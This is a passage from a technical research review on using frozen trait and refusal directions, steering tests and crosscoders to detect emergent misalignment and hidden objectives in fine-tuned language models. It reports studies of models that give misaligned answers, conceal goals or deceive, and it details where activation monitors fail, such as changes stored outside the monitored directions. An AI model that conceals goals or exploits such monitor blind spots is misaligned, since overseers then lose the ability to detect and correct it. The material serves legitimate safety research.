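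The difference of means, the usual way to construct trait directions, behaved almost exactly like logistic regression. Refitting recovered only part of the separation at the template. The length probe, a control unrelated to harm, also lost separation at the template, even in models that kept refusing, so any frozen direction may lose some accuracy at that token after any fine-tuning.

Near-perfect scores may overstate how well the probes detect harmful requests, because Cao and colleagues took their harmful and harmless requests from different collections, which made them easier to tell apart. On requests from collections not used to train the probes, the AUC against ordinary requests was only 0.83 to 0.96 even in the original models, and the fine-tuned models lost some separation at the request as well.

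Retention at the template was lower in models whose compliance with harmful requests had risen more (a rank correlation of −0.87 across all 138 models). Within a single model, the harmful requests it complied with had usually moved furthest. On a scale where the original model's harmless average is 0 and its harmful average is 1, their median was 0.39, compared with 0.62 for the requests the model still refused. At the request's last token, the requests it complied with were still at 0.95.

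These results suggest that the probe measures different things at the two tokens. In the original models, the template probe flagged 47% to 83% of a set of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, while the request probe flagged 1% to 6%. Cao and colleagues conclude that the template reading resembles the model's inclination to refuse, while the request reading is closer to the request's topic. The drop at the template may therefore be a fairly accurate measure of a change in that inclination. Because they did not intervene on the activations, they can't say whether the drift causes the compliance or only accompanies it.

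Laubrock found a related division in a very different task, judging whether German texts were written by humans or AI. Post-training changed how well models answered, and in two models he swapped internal states between checkpoints to locate the change. From the middle layers onwards, swapping states at positions after the text transferred the change, but swapping states at positions within the text did not.

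The token at which a trait direction is read therefore determines what the reading measures. Lambert's method reads the last token of the prompt, which in a chat model is normally the last token of the template, where frozen readings are least stable. After fine-tuning, a malice direction might still detect malice in a user's message but no longer predict whether the assistant is about to be malicious. Researchers should test both, using stored text for detection and the last prompt token for prediction, and compare each reading only with the original model's reading at the same token. Cao and colleagues did not test the answer tokens, which the standard extraction recipe uses.

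Absolute retention at the template is not comparable between models. Qwen3-32B kept 0.57 to 0.76 of its separation while its harmful compliance rose by 11 to 20 points. Some versions of Gemma-3-12B kept only 0.42 to 0.50, although their harmful compliance rose by 8 points or less. A single cut-off for "valid" would therefore misclassify one model or the other.

It also helps to take readings during training, because the final model alone can't show whether the reading or the behaviour changed first. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention at the template had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps. The median rise in harmful compliance was 9 points by then and 22 points by the end.

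### Seven trait directions during training

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked frozen trait directions through the training of four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The traits were honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they combined 30 questions with five system prompts that called for the trait and five that called for its opposite. They took activations at the last prompt token instead of averaging over answers, so the directions are not quite standard persona vectors.

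Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations and measured how far the average had moved along each direction:

Δsₜ = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · dₜ

Here h̄₀ is the average activation before training, h̄ₖ is the average at checkpoint k, and dₜ is the unit-length direction for trait t. This gives seven numbers per checkpoint. Activations in one model can be about 80 times as long as in another, so Nghiem and colleagues divided the numbers by the length of h̄₀ before comparing models.

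The training data included harmless mathematics and three kinds of data that can cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, bad medical advice and risky financial advice. The team asked each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o score the answers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers were misaligned.

A single axis of drift accounted for 78.6% of the variance in the seven numbers, and movement along it mainly meant lower harmlessness and helpfulness with higher power-seeking. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced the real drift with random drift of the same size, the main axis accounted for as much as 54.5% of the variance (the 95th percentile of their simulations). The real drift is clearly more orderly than chance, but part of the pattern comes from the choice of traits, because their directions overlap.

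To turn the readings into an alarm, the researchers fitted a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. They fitted a separate forest for each model, using runs with four datasets, and tested the forests on 468 checkpoints from runs with three other datasets. The alarm missed four of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and went off falsely on five of the other 251 (2.0%). All five came from runs that later became dangerous.

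The team compared this monitor with simpler ones, including an "evil" direction that they rebuilt from Chen, Arditi and colleagues' published prompts:

| Reading | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| "Evil" direction, linear model | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| "Evil" direction, random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% |
| Main axis of drift, random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% |
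| Total size of the activation shift, random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% |

The old evil direction was still informative, with an AUC of 0.939 for the linear model, but every version of it performed much worse than the combined monitor. Seven directions for unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints. The combined monitor's advantage therefore depends on which traits it uses, not just on having seven measurements instead of one.

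Nghiem and colleagues treat the seven directions as a joint coordinate system, not as separate trait probes, so it would still be a mistake to read each number as a measurement of its trait. When they removed traits one at a time, a monitor left with honesty alone missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints. But monitors built on other combinations also worked, and the most useful traits differed between models, so this result doesn't show that emergent misalignment is mainly a loss of honesty.

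The monitor also gave little early warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it flagged 16 at the same checkpoint as the behavioural test, four earlier and four later. Its main advantage is that it takes fewer resources, because it needs no generated answers or judge.

### When a shifted average means a changed trait

Harmless training can also produce a large shift along trait directions. Nghiem and colleagues tested this with a dataset of stories that endorse reckless extreme sports. They had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each prompt, then trained each model on either 1,000 of the reckless stories or the safe stories for the same prompts, with three seeds for each.

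Training on safe stories and training on reckless stories both moved the models along the main axis of drift. The drift from safe stories was 72% as large as the drift from reckless stories in Llama and 65% as large in Qwen. But the models trained on safe stories gave misaligned answers at most 0.5% of the time, compared with 7% to 26% for those trained on reckless stories. The random forest distinguished the two groups fairly well because it used the full pattern of seven numbers. Overall, it missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints, with 0.9% false alarms, but it missed four of the eight dangerous Qwen checkpoints.

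Long training has a similar effect. Over 626 steps on ordinary Alpaca data, all four models stayed below the 6% limit, but an alarm based only on the distance along the main axis wrongly flagged about 69% of checkpoints. An alarm that also accounted for the number of training steps flagged none in three models and 2.8% in Gemma. The harmless control therefore has to match the amount of training.

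Stored text offers another way to separate a general offset from a change in the trait. Researchers can run the fine-tuned model over a fixed set of answers with and without the trait, and use their average projections m₁ and m₀ as reference points. A projection p from the model's own answers then becomes

r = (p − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

In the earlier worked example, evil answers projected to 6.4 on average and harmless ones to 1.4, so a reading of 2.0 gives r = 0.12. Suppose that after fine-tuning, the model's own answers average 4.0. If the stored answers now project to 8.4 and 3.4, r is still 0.12, and the higher reading comes from an offset of 2.0 shared by all the answers. If the stored answers still project to 6.4 and 1.4, r is 0.52, and the model's own answers have moved to about halfway between the harmless and evil ones.

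This correction assumes that fine-tuning shifts stored answers and the model's own answers by the same amount, which researchers can check on a harmless fine-tune. Both must use the same prompt format and tokens. The correction also becomes unreliable if m₁ and m₀ have moved close together, because small errors then produce large changes in r. Researchers should therefore check retention first and interpret the average level only if retention is high.

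Even a corrected shift shows only that the activations have become more like those for text that shows the trait. Nghiem and colleagues could link their readings to a change in the trait because they had also measured behaviour at every checkpoint. If a model hides its goal, its answers to ordinary questions may not provide that check.

### When to recalibrate

A threshold depends on the data as well as the direction, so it needs recalibrating for new test data even without any fine-tuning. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe requests in his training prompts. With the same base models, it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the independent set.

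Rewording the extraction prompts can have a similar effect. When Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4.1 paraphrase all 70 of their system prompts and extracted the directions again, the monitor's AUC fell only from about 0.99 to 0.984, but at the same threshold it missed 8.8% of dangerous checkpoints instead of 1.8%. Researchers who compare an old direction with a re-extracted one should therefore use identical prompts, or they may mistake an effect of wording for an effect of training.

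The training method also matters. Nghiem and colleagues applied monitors calibrated on LoRA runs to models trained with full fine-tuning. The random forest still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUC of 0.93, but the monitor missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints. A lower alarm threshold would have cut the misses to 8.9% with 2.6% false alarms, but they needed the test labels to find that threshold. The drift levelled off within about 10 steps under full fine-tuning, compared with about 60 under LoRA, so the same reading corresponded to a different stage of training.

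When the starting model was already misaligned, the monitor never raised an alarm, and recalibration did not make it reliable. After recalibration, it flagged every safe checkpoint at low thresholds, and at one of the better settings it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints with 10% false alarms. A likely reason is that the readings measure change from the start of training, so any misalignment already present counts as zero. An auditor without a clean earlier version of a model would face the same problem, because they would have no trustworthy baseline to subtract.

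Calibration also needs examples of the failure the monitor is meant to detect. In a further test, Nghiem and colleagues left all harmful-advice data and the extreme-sports data out of the calibration set. This left three dangerous checkpoints for calibrating Llama's monitor, none for Qwen's or Gemma's, and 65 for Mistral's. The first three monitors missed every dangerous checkpoint in the advice runs, while Mistral's missed only 1.9%. For hidden objectives, the examples would have to come from model organisms whose goals researchers already know, because a model that successfully conceals its objective could pass a behavioural test and be labelled safe.

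Neither Cao and colleagues nor Nghiem and colleagues studied a model with a concealed goal. Cao and colleagues used ordinary training data, and the misaligned models that Nghiem and colleagues studied gave bad answers openly. Nghiem and colleagues leave to future work both hidden backdoors, where bad behaviour appears only after a trigger, and models that behave differently under evaluation. Their 115 neutral prompts might never activate such behaviour, and then the average reading would stay the same no matter how well the directions had survived.

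One precaution is to repeat the reading under different system prompts. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) did this with probes for whether a model treats a statement as real. It fitted the probes on the unmodified model, checked that they generalised, and then applied them unchanged to fine-tuned model organisms. It took readings with a plain prompt, a chat without a system prompt, a generic system prompt, and a system prompt for PRISM-4, AuditBench's fictional assistant. Although these probes measure beliefs, the same comparison for a trait would show whether the reading changes only when the prompt activates the hidden behaviour. The original model also needs to be read under the same prompts, because a new system prompt can shift a projection without any training.

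## Steering the fine-tuned model with the old direction

A frozen direction can keep separating malicious text from harmless text without influencing what the fine-tuned model writes, as in model A of the toy example. To test whether it still has a causal effect, researchers add it to the fine-tuned model's activations and check whether the trait appears. Old directions have often produced the trait, including in models with hidden behaviours, but a few have had almost no effect.

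### The transfer test

While the fine-tuned model writes its answers, researchers add the scaled push described earlier to each activation h at one layer:

h ← h + c · μ · v / |v|

Here v is the frozen direction, μ is the average length of the fine-tuned model's activations at that layer, and c sets the dose as a fraction of μ. A judge model scores the answers for the trait, and the effect of steering is

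Δ = mean trait score with steering − mean trait score without steering

The questions and sampling settings must be the same in both runs.

Researchers have to measure μ, the average activation length, in the model they are steering. If activations have an average length of 50 in the original model and 100 in the fine-tuned one, an unscaled direction of length 10 gives a 20% push in the first but only a 10% push in the second. Most transformers rescale activations before each layer uses them, so the relative size of the push matters more than its absolute size. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a variant that multiplies the direction by the length of each individual activation, which keeps the push proportional at every token.

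An increase in the trait score means little without two further comparisons. Random directions of the same length show whether any push of that size would have a similar effect. The re-extracted direction shows how far the fine-tuned model can be steered at all. Dividing the two effects gives a transfer ratio:

T = Δ with the old direction / Δ with the re-extracted direction

Suppose the malice score is 5 without steering, 7 with random directions, 29 with the old direction and 35 with the re-extracted one. Then T = (29 − 5)/(35 − 5) = 0.8, so the old direction has kept most of its effect. If the re-extracted direction had raised the score only to 8, a weak result from the old direction would be little evidence about its validity, because the model would be hard to steer toward malice with either direction.

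Scaling by μ doesn't make doses fully equivalent across models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had to retune c when moving from base to chat models. For impoliteness in Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model, they used 0.15 on the base model and 0.7 on the chat version. Comparing trait scores over a range of doses, up to the point where answers become incoherent, is therefore better than choosing a single value of c.

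### Directions from early pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran the most thorough transfer test of trait directions. They extracted directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining. The first usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Before that, the model could not write coherent text that showed the traits, so the representations may have formed even earlier. Steering towards evil reached full strength almost immediately, whereas steering towards humour still barely worked at the end of pretraining.

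The earliest usable directions still steered the finished chat model, even though their cosine with the directions at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Directions from later checkpoints generally steered it more strongly.

To see where the effect changed, the team applied the base model's directions after each of OLMo's three post-training stages: supervised fine-tuning on written answers, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The directions kept working after every stage. Supervised fine-tuning had mixed effects, including stronger steering towards evil. Most of the suppression occurred during DPO, and reinforcement learning added a little more.

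When the team re-extracted directions from the post-trained models and steered each model with its own, the effects for evil and sycophancy also fell at DPO. The suppression therefore doesn't show that the old directions were outdated, because the model had become harder to steer towards those traits with either set. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that the effect for evil rose after supervised fine-tuning because directions are easier to extract from a chat model. That can't explain the rise in the transfer test, where every direction came from a base checkpoint. The change in prompt format is a likelier cause, since they tested each post-trained model in its own chat format.

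To check that the effects were specific to the traits, they also steered the base checkpoints with random directions and with directions computed after shuffling the labels on the extraction answers. The real directions had effects three to ten times as large. For sycophancy, the control directions lowered the score in eight of ten cases, while the real direction raised it by as much as 42.5 points. A study of a fine-tuned model would need to repeat these controls on that model, because fine-tuning may change how it responds to steering in an arbitrary direction.

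The results for Apertus-8B were similar, except for the evil trait. The model's earliest public checkpoint is 1.4% of the way through pretraining, and impoliteness and sycophancy directions from early checkpoints still steered the chat model. Evil directions also steered the base model, but those taken before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the chat model. Part of the difference may come from steering strength. To keep the chat model's answers coherent, the team used c = 0.3 for evil, compared with 0.5 for sycophancy and 0.7 for impoliteness.

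These tests cover far more training than a typical fine-tune with a hidden objective, so they are good evidence that trait directions can survive a small LoRA addition. But none of the post-training taught the models to conceal a goal, and the result for evil in Apertus shows that success with one trait doesn't guarantee success with another.

### How low cosine and working steering can coexist

Like OLMo's early directions, some other directions steer well despite a low cosine. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted three evil directions from the final base checkpoint, using character descriptions, dialogues and stories. Their pairwise cosines were all below 0.5, but each direction raised the evil score by 10 to 13 points on average.

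One reason steering with the old direction can still work is that it partly overlaps with the new one. If the cosine between them is 0.3, a unit step along the old direction moves the activation 0.3 units along the new one. At c = 0.5, the step is half a typical activation's length, so the activation moves 0.15 of that length along the new direction, which may be enough to bring out the trait.

Another reason is that later layers may ignore much of a push. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, set out the mathematics. For a small push αv, the change in the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens is approximately

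change in output ≈ αJv

where J is the Jacobian, a matrix of how much each output score changes for a small change in each activation number. If some vector n has no effect on the output, so that Jn = 0, then

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

Steering with v and with v + n has the same effect if adding n to the activations never changes the output, even when the two vectors point in very different directions. For example, suppose activations have two components and the output depends only on the first. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) both raise the first component by 0.6, so they steer identically, although their cosine similarity is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28.

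To tell these explanations apart, researchers can remove the old direction's component along the re-extracted direction and steer with the remainder. If the remainder has no effect, the old direction was working through its overlap with the re-extracted one. If the remainder still brings out the trait, the old direction also influences the output by another route.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their argument on five traits in a Llama model and a Qwen model. For each trait, they compared the usual difference of means with the direction along which activations varied most. The cosines between the two directions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but steering with either one gave trait scores within 0.27 standard deviations of each other. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because two directions that both do almost nothing would also produce matching scores. How far each direction moved the score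 from the unsteered level matters especially for the pair with a cosine of −0.54, since those two point in largely opposite directions.

Other evidence suggests that one direction cannot always replace another. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve a model's mathematics. They then trained two more vectors that had to be perpendicular to the originals at the same layers, but neither performed as well as the original.

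A low cosine similarity between the trait directions from before and after fine-tuning is a reason to run the steering test, but it can't replace the test. Successful steering doesn't prove that the direction is unchanged, or that the model uses it when it shows the trait without steering.

### Partial and failed transfers

Du, Li and colleagues found that one direction can transfer almost perfectly from a base model to its post-trained versions while another fails. In Llama-3.1-8B, they used truthfulness directions to flip the model's judgment of whether a statement was true. On a scale where 1 is a complete flip, the base model's direction scored within 0.04 of the post-trained models' own directions on all six datasets.

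Refusal was different. The team added the refusal direction on harmless requests to cause refusals, and removed it on harmful requests to prevent them. The table shows the percentage of answers that began with a refusal:

| Model steered | Source of direction | Harmless requests, direction added | Harmful requests, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | No steering | 1 | 99 |
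| After supervised fine-tuning | Same model | 100 | 79 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Base model | 85 | 99 |
| Chat model | No steering | 0 | 98 |
| Chat model | Same model | 100 | 1 |
| Chat model | Supervised fine-tuned model | 98 | 36 |
| Chat model | Base model | 8 | 95 |

In the supervised fine-tuned model, adding the base direction usually caused a refusal, but removing it prevented none. The direction could still produce refusals even though the model did not rely on it. In the chat model, adding the base direction failed to cause refusals, and removing it failed to prevent them. Du, Li and colleagues added each direction at its original length, without scaling it to the model they were steering, so the failure to cause refusals may be partly because the added vector was too short. Length can't explain the failure to prevent refusals, because removing a direction has the same effect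 whatever its length.

A direction can also lose control over behaviour while the information stays readable. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, by Liu and Sreedhar, tested models on questions that tempt people into errors such as ignoring base rates. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering along a bias direction moved the rate of tempting wrong answers from 31% to 69%, in step with the steering strength. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a related model trained to reason at length, the same method moved the rate by only 5 percentage points, with no consistent trend, although a linear probe could still detect the distinction.

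This resembles model A in the toy example, but Liu and Sreedhar did not calibrate the steering to the second model, and they do not rule out that a calibrated or more flexible intervention would work. The two models are also siblings, so the result doesn't directly test whether an original model's direction survives fine-tuning.

Sinii and colleagues transferred steering vectors from base models to their chat versions. They scored each transfer on the same scale as T, where 1 means that the borrowed vectors improved mathematics as much as the recipient's own. Transfer from base to chat scored 0.94 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.55 in Qwen2.5-7B. Transfer from chat to base scored only 0.38, 0.28 and 0.36, respectively. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the ordinary 7B chat model worse at mathematics (−0.34). All these vectors were trained on a reward rather than computed as a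 difference of means, so they are only an analogy for trait directions.

In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared old and new refusal directions in a version of Llama-2-7B-chat fine-tuned on medical data. Instead of adding a vector to the activations, they edited the weights of one layer to amplify whatever that layer already wrote along the direction:

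W ← W + α r rᵀ W

Here r is the refusal direction and α sets the strength. They tried each direction at the layer where their search had found the best refusal direction in the original model, and at the layer where it had found the best one in the fine-tuned model. The table shows how often two kinds of attack succeeded, in per cent:

| Direction | Layer | Optimised text added to the request | Manipulated sampling |
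|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 31 | 18.4 |
| Old | Fine-tuned model's | 4 | 10.8 |
| Old | Original model's | 20 | 11.6 |
| New | Fine-tuned model's | 25 | 16.4 |
| New | Original model's | 27 | 18.6 |

The old direction steered the fine-tuned model better than the new one did, so re-extraction doesn't always give a better direction, and T can be greater than 1. The old direction worked best at the fine-tuned model's layer, so a transfer test that tried only the original layer would have underestimated it.

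Chhabra and colleagues examined the fine-tuned model's layer to explain the old direction's advantage. The difference they found was that amplifying the old direction acted mainly on harmful requests at the last prompt token, while amplifying the new one was much less selective. Both directions had weakened by similar amounts, so weakening could not explain the advantage. Fine-tuning had reduced the separation between harmful and harmless requests along both directions, and the layer wrote about a quarter less along each. Almost none of this loss came from changes to the layer's own weights, so it must have come from earlier layers.

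That advantage may be due more to token position than to whether the direction was extracted before or after fine-tuning. The search took the old direction from the last prompt token and the new one from four tokens earlier. The result also comes from a single fine-tuned model, so it is best treated as a reason to try several layers and token positions.

### Honesty steering in models with hidden behaviours

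*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest direct evidence on concealed goals. It applies an honesty direction from the original Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, unchanged, to AuditBench models that had learned to hide their behaviour.

The direction was extracted from 50 written scenarios in which the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. Each scenario had two versions, one with a system prompt that ended with an instruction to report truthfully and one with an instruction to deflect. A classifier fitted to the activations averaged over each answer gave a direction close to the usual difference of means.

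Their steering acts only on tokens that look dishonest. In one version, if a token's projection p is below a boundary m, the method raises it to a target s:

h ← h + (s − p) v / |v|  if p < m

A second version reflects the projection across the boundary. Both the boundary and the target come from the original model, so this method depends on the old scale as well as the old direction. If fine-tuning had raised every projection, as in model C of the toy example, the method might never change a projection.

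An investigator agent that could use this steering identified the hidden behaviour in about 80% to 90% of cases. AuditBench's own honesty-steering tool achieved about 40% on the same models. Sheshadri and colleagues had computed that tool's vector separately for each target model, because the same prompts produce different activation differences in models with different weights. The two tools also used different examples, layers and steering rules, so these results don't show that the old honesty direction was better than a re-extracted one. A controlled comparison would extract both directions by the same recipe and steer with the same rule.

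Honesty may also be a special case. Sheshadri and colleagues re-extracted persona vectors from the target models for pirate, cartoonishly evil, Shakespearean and paranoid characters, and these revealed less about the hidden behaviours than honesty vectors did. So being able to steer a model towards malice would not necessarily help an auditor discover what it is hiding.

Herbster and colleagues also tested a version of the model with emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Without steering, it scored 46.2% on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The two versions of the steering method raised this to 79.4% and 74.6%, close to the 81.2% and 75.5% they achieved on the original model. The direction clearly kept its effect, but this doesn't establish Herbster and colleagues' further conclusion that the fine-tuning did not rotate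 the honesty direction. An old direction can steer well even when its cosine similarity with the one found in the fine-tuned model is low.

### What successful steering shows about a hidden objective

If steering with the old malice direction makes the animal-welfare assistant malicious, the network can still produce malice through that direction, but this doesn't show that malice has anything to do with the foie gras recipes. Similarly, if steering towards honesty makes the assistant reveal its goal, this shows that strong enough steering can produce a confession, but not that dishonesty caused the concealment.

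*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) similarly found that features can influence a model's behaviour without explaining it. Intervening on features associated with deception changed models' preferences, so the features had causal effects. But a profit-maximising persona increased concealment even when concealment worked against the persona's stated goal. The paper concludes that the experiments did not identify a deceptive objective belonging to the model.

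A direction for concealment may be a better candidate than one for malice. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives* extracted such a direction from MiniMax-M2.5, a reasoning model, by comparing system prompts that gave the model a goal with prompts that also told it to keep the goal out of its written reasoning. At least in this prompted setting, malicious and cosmetic goals gave similar directions, with nearly identical effects when used for steering.

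### Subtracting the direction

To test whether a trait contributes to the hidden behaviour, researchers can take the trait direction away and see whether the behaviour persists. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) describes adding a direction as a test of whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, and removing it as complementary evidence that it is necessary. With v scaled to length one, complete removal is

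h ← h − (h · v) v

In the earlier example, the malice direction was (0.6, 0.8) and an activation at (2, 1) projected to 2.0. Removing the direction moves the activation to (0.8, −0.6), where its projection is zero. That is well below the average projection for harmless answers, which was 1.4. A gentler test subtracts only 0.6 units along the direction, which moves the activation to (1.64, 0.52) and lowers its projection to that average.

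A good steering target for a model with a hidden objective is the average projection of the control model that pursues the same goal openly. Steering towards honesty already subtracts dishonesty, but Herbster and colleagues' target method can push tokens beyond the average for honest answers. That is useful for getting a confession, but matching the control model's average better tests whether a difference in dishonesty explains the concealment.

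The researchers should score the goal and its concealment separately. For the animal-welfare assistant, subtracting the old dishonesty direction could have these results:

| Still switches recipes | Still denies having a goal | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither behaviour depends on the direction where researchers removed it |
| Yes | No | The denials depend on it, but the goal does not |
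| No | Yes | The recipe switching depends on it, and the denials may be a reflex |
| No | No | Both depend on it, or the intervention has damaged the model more generally |

Random directions and coherence scores help rule out general damage to the model as the explanation for a steering effect. In one experiment in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), six random directions changed a fabrication score of 6.2 to values between 4.1 and 10.5, so a small drop after subtracting a deception direction would be weak evidence of an effect specific to that direction.

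The same paper found that the source of the direction could reverse the result. Without steering, the model's score for deceiving by omission was 49.7. Subtracting a deception direction taken from the last prompt token lowered it to 14.0. Subtracting a direction taken from the answer tokens lowered the score to 37.4 at half that strength, but raised it to 55.2 at the same strength and to 75.4 at one and a half times the strength, when many answers had become incoherent. The standard method for finding trait directions also uses answer tokens, so researchers should test several strengths rather than assume that subtracting the direction suppresses the trait.

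If the hidden behaviour persists after subtraction, the trait may still have contributed to it, because the model may have other ways to produce it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) removed the refusal direction from the weights of several models and then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions. Refusals often returned, although the fine-tuning had left the edit almost intact. Removing the direction at every layer and testing related traits reduces the uncertainty about the trait's role. If the behaviour still persists, researchers can run the same test on features found outside the trait directions, for example with a crosscoder, which learns a shared dictionary of features for the original and fine-tuned models.

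## Finding what changed outside the trait directions

A fine-tuned model could pass every test described so far and still have a hidden objective, because those tests cover only a few directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose researchers check seven trait directions in a model with 4,096 numbers per token. Fine-tuning could store a goal in the other 4,089 dimensions and leave all seven directions, and every reading along them, unchanged. To find such a change, researchers have to compare whole activations.

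### Splitting the activation difference

The activation difference is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original model's on the same input:

δ = h_ft − h_orig

Its span with respect to the traits is easiest to handle with a matrix V that has one trait direction in each column. The part of δ that some combination of the trait directions can reproduce is

δ_in = V (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀ δ

and the remainder is δ_out = δ − δ_in. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of δ, and the share of the change that lies inside the span is

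share inside = |δ_in|² / |δ|²

Suppose the trait directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation difference is (3, 4, 12). The directions span the plane of the first two axes, so the part of the difference inside that plane is (3, 4, 0) and the remainder is (0, 0, 12). The part inside accounts for 25/169, or 15%, of the squared length. Adding up the squared projections onto each direction would give (3² + 5²)/169, or 20%, because the two directions overlap and some of the movement is counted twice. The term (VᵀV)⁻¹ corrects for this overlap.

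If δ pointed in a random direction, the span of k trait directions in d dimensions would contain, on average, k/d of its squared length. For seven directions in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.17%. A share of 3% would be well above chance but would still leave nearly all of the change unexplained. As with cosines, the chance level is higher if activations vary mostly along a few dimensions, so the share measured in a harmless fine-tune is a better baseline.

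The result also depends on which inputs researchers average over. An average over ordinary text shows only the changes that fine-tuning made on all inputs. If a model's activations move one way on recipe questions and the opposite way on questions about its goals, the movements partly cancel in the average. It is safer to calculate the share for each prompt separately and to include prompts that should bring out the hidden behaviour.

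Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, made a similar measurement on versions of Qwen2.5-32B trained on insecure code. The cosine between the activation drift and a direction for a misaligned persona ranged from +0.17 with rank-1 LoRA to −0.10 with full fine-tuning, so the persona direction accounted for about 3% and 1% of the drift's squared length, respectively. On the same data, 3.4% of answers were misaligned after rank-32 LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. With an independent probe, however, the cosine was negative for every version of the chat model they had trained. Full fine-tuning still gave the lowest value, so the ordering is more trustworthy than the sign of the cosine.

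Researchers who measured drift back towards the base model found that it was large, but it was not specific to emergent misalignment and was nearly perpendicular to the persona direction. A large change outside the trait directions is therefore a normal result of fine-tuning and not in itself a sign of a hidden objective, so researchers have to find out what that change contains.

Some changes don't appear in an average difference at all. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gave models a range of personas to play and measured how many directions the resulting activations varied along. Its measure is the participation ratio:

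PR = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

Here each λ is the variance along one principal axis of the persona activations. Four variances of 4 give a ratio of 4, while variances of 13, 1, 1 and 1, which have the same total, give about 1.5. Moving every persona by the same amount towards malice would leave the ratio unchanged. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the personas varied along fewer effective directions, especially near the final layers. This result comes from one training run per condition. Measuring movement along a malice direction could easily miss this kind of change, because the personas may become more alike without their average moving along that direction.

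### How a crosscoder compares two models

The remainder usually mixes many changes, so researchers need a way to separate them. A sparse autoencoder does this for one model by writing each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which can learn one dictionary for two models. A common version works as follows:

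1. Run both models on the same text and take their activations at the same layer.
2. Use a separate encoder for each model to score every feature in the dictionary, and average the two models' scores.
3. Keep only the highest scores and set the rest to zero. The result is the shared code z.
4. Reconstruct each model's activation from z with that model's own decoder: x̂_orig = D_orig z and x̂_ft = D_ft z.
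5. Adjust the encoders and decoders to reduce the reconstruction errors.

Each feature therefore has one level of activity but two decoder vectors, d_orig and d_ft, which give its direction in each model. The relative decoder norm compares their lengths:

R = |d_ft| / (|d_orig| + |d_ft|)

A feature with R near 0.5 contributes about equally to both models, and one with R near 1 contributes almost only to the fine-tuned model. If a feature's decoder vector has length 3 in the fine-tuned model and 1 in the original, R is 0.75. The cosine between the two decoder vectors compares the feature's direction before and after fine-tuning, as with trait directions, but the crosscoder provides this comparison for every feature in the dictionary, including those nobody thought to look for.

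In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared a small Claude base model with a fine-tuned version. They measured the cosine similarity between each shared feature's directions in the two models. The distribution peaked near 1 but extended to negative values. They interpret the features with low similarity as ones that both models have but use differently.

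The standard crosscoder tends to miss small, narrow changes because of what its training rewards. For activations x_m from each model m, its loss is

L = Σₘ |x_m − x̂_m|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (|d_orig,i| + |d_ft,i|)

where fᵢ is the activity of feature i and λ sets the penalty for using features. A shared feature incurs the penalty in both models, but it also reduces the error in both. Suppose that representing a feature in one model reduces the error by 5 and costs 2, for a net gain of 3. Sharing it between two models gives a gain of 6. When the dictionary has too few places for everything, shared features win them.

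A feature for a narrow change also does little to reduce the error, because the change is small and rare. If fine-tuning adds a component of length 1 on 1% of tokens, a feature for it can reduce the average squared error by at most 0.01. A common feature of length 3 that appears on 20% of tokens in both models reduces it by 2 × 0.2 × 9 = 3.6, or 360 times as much.

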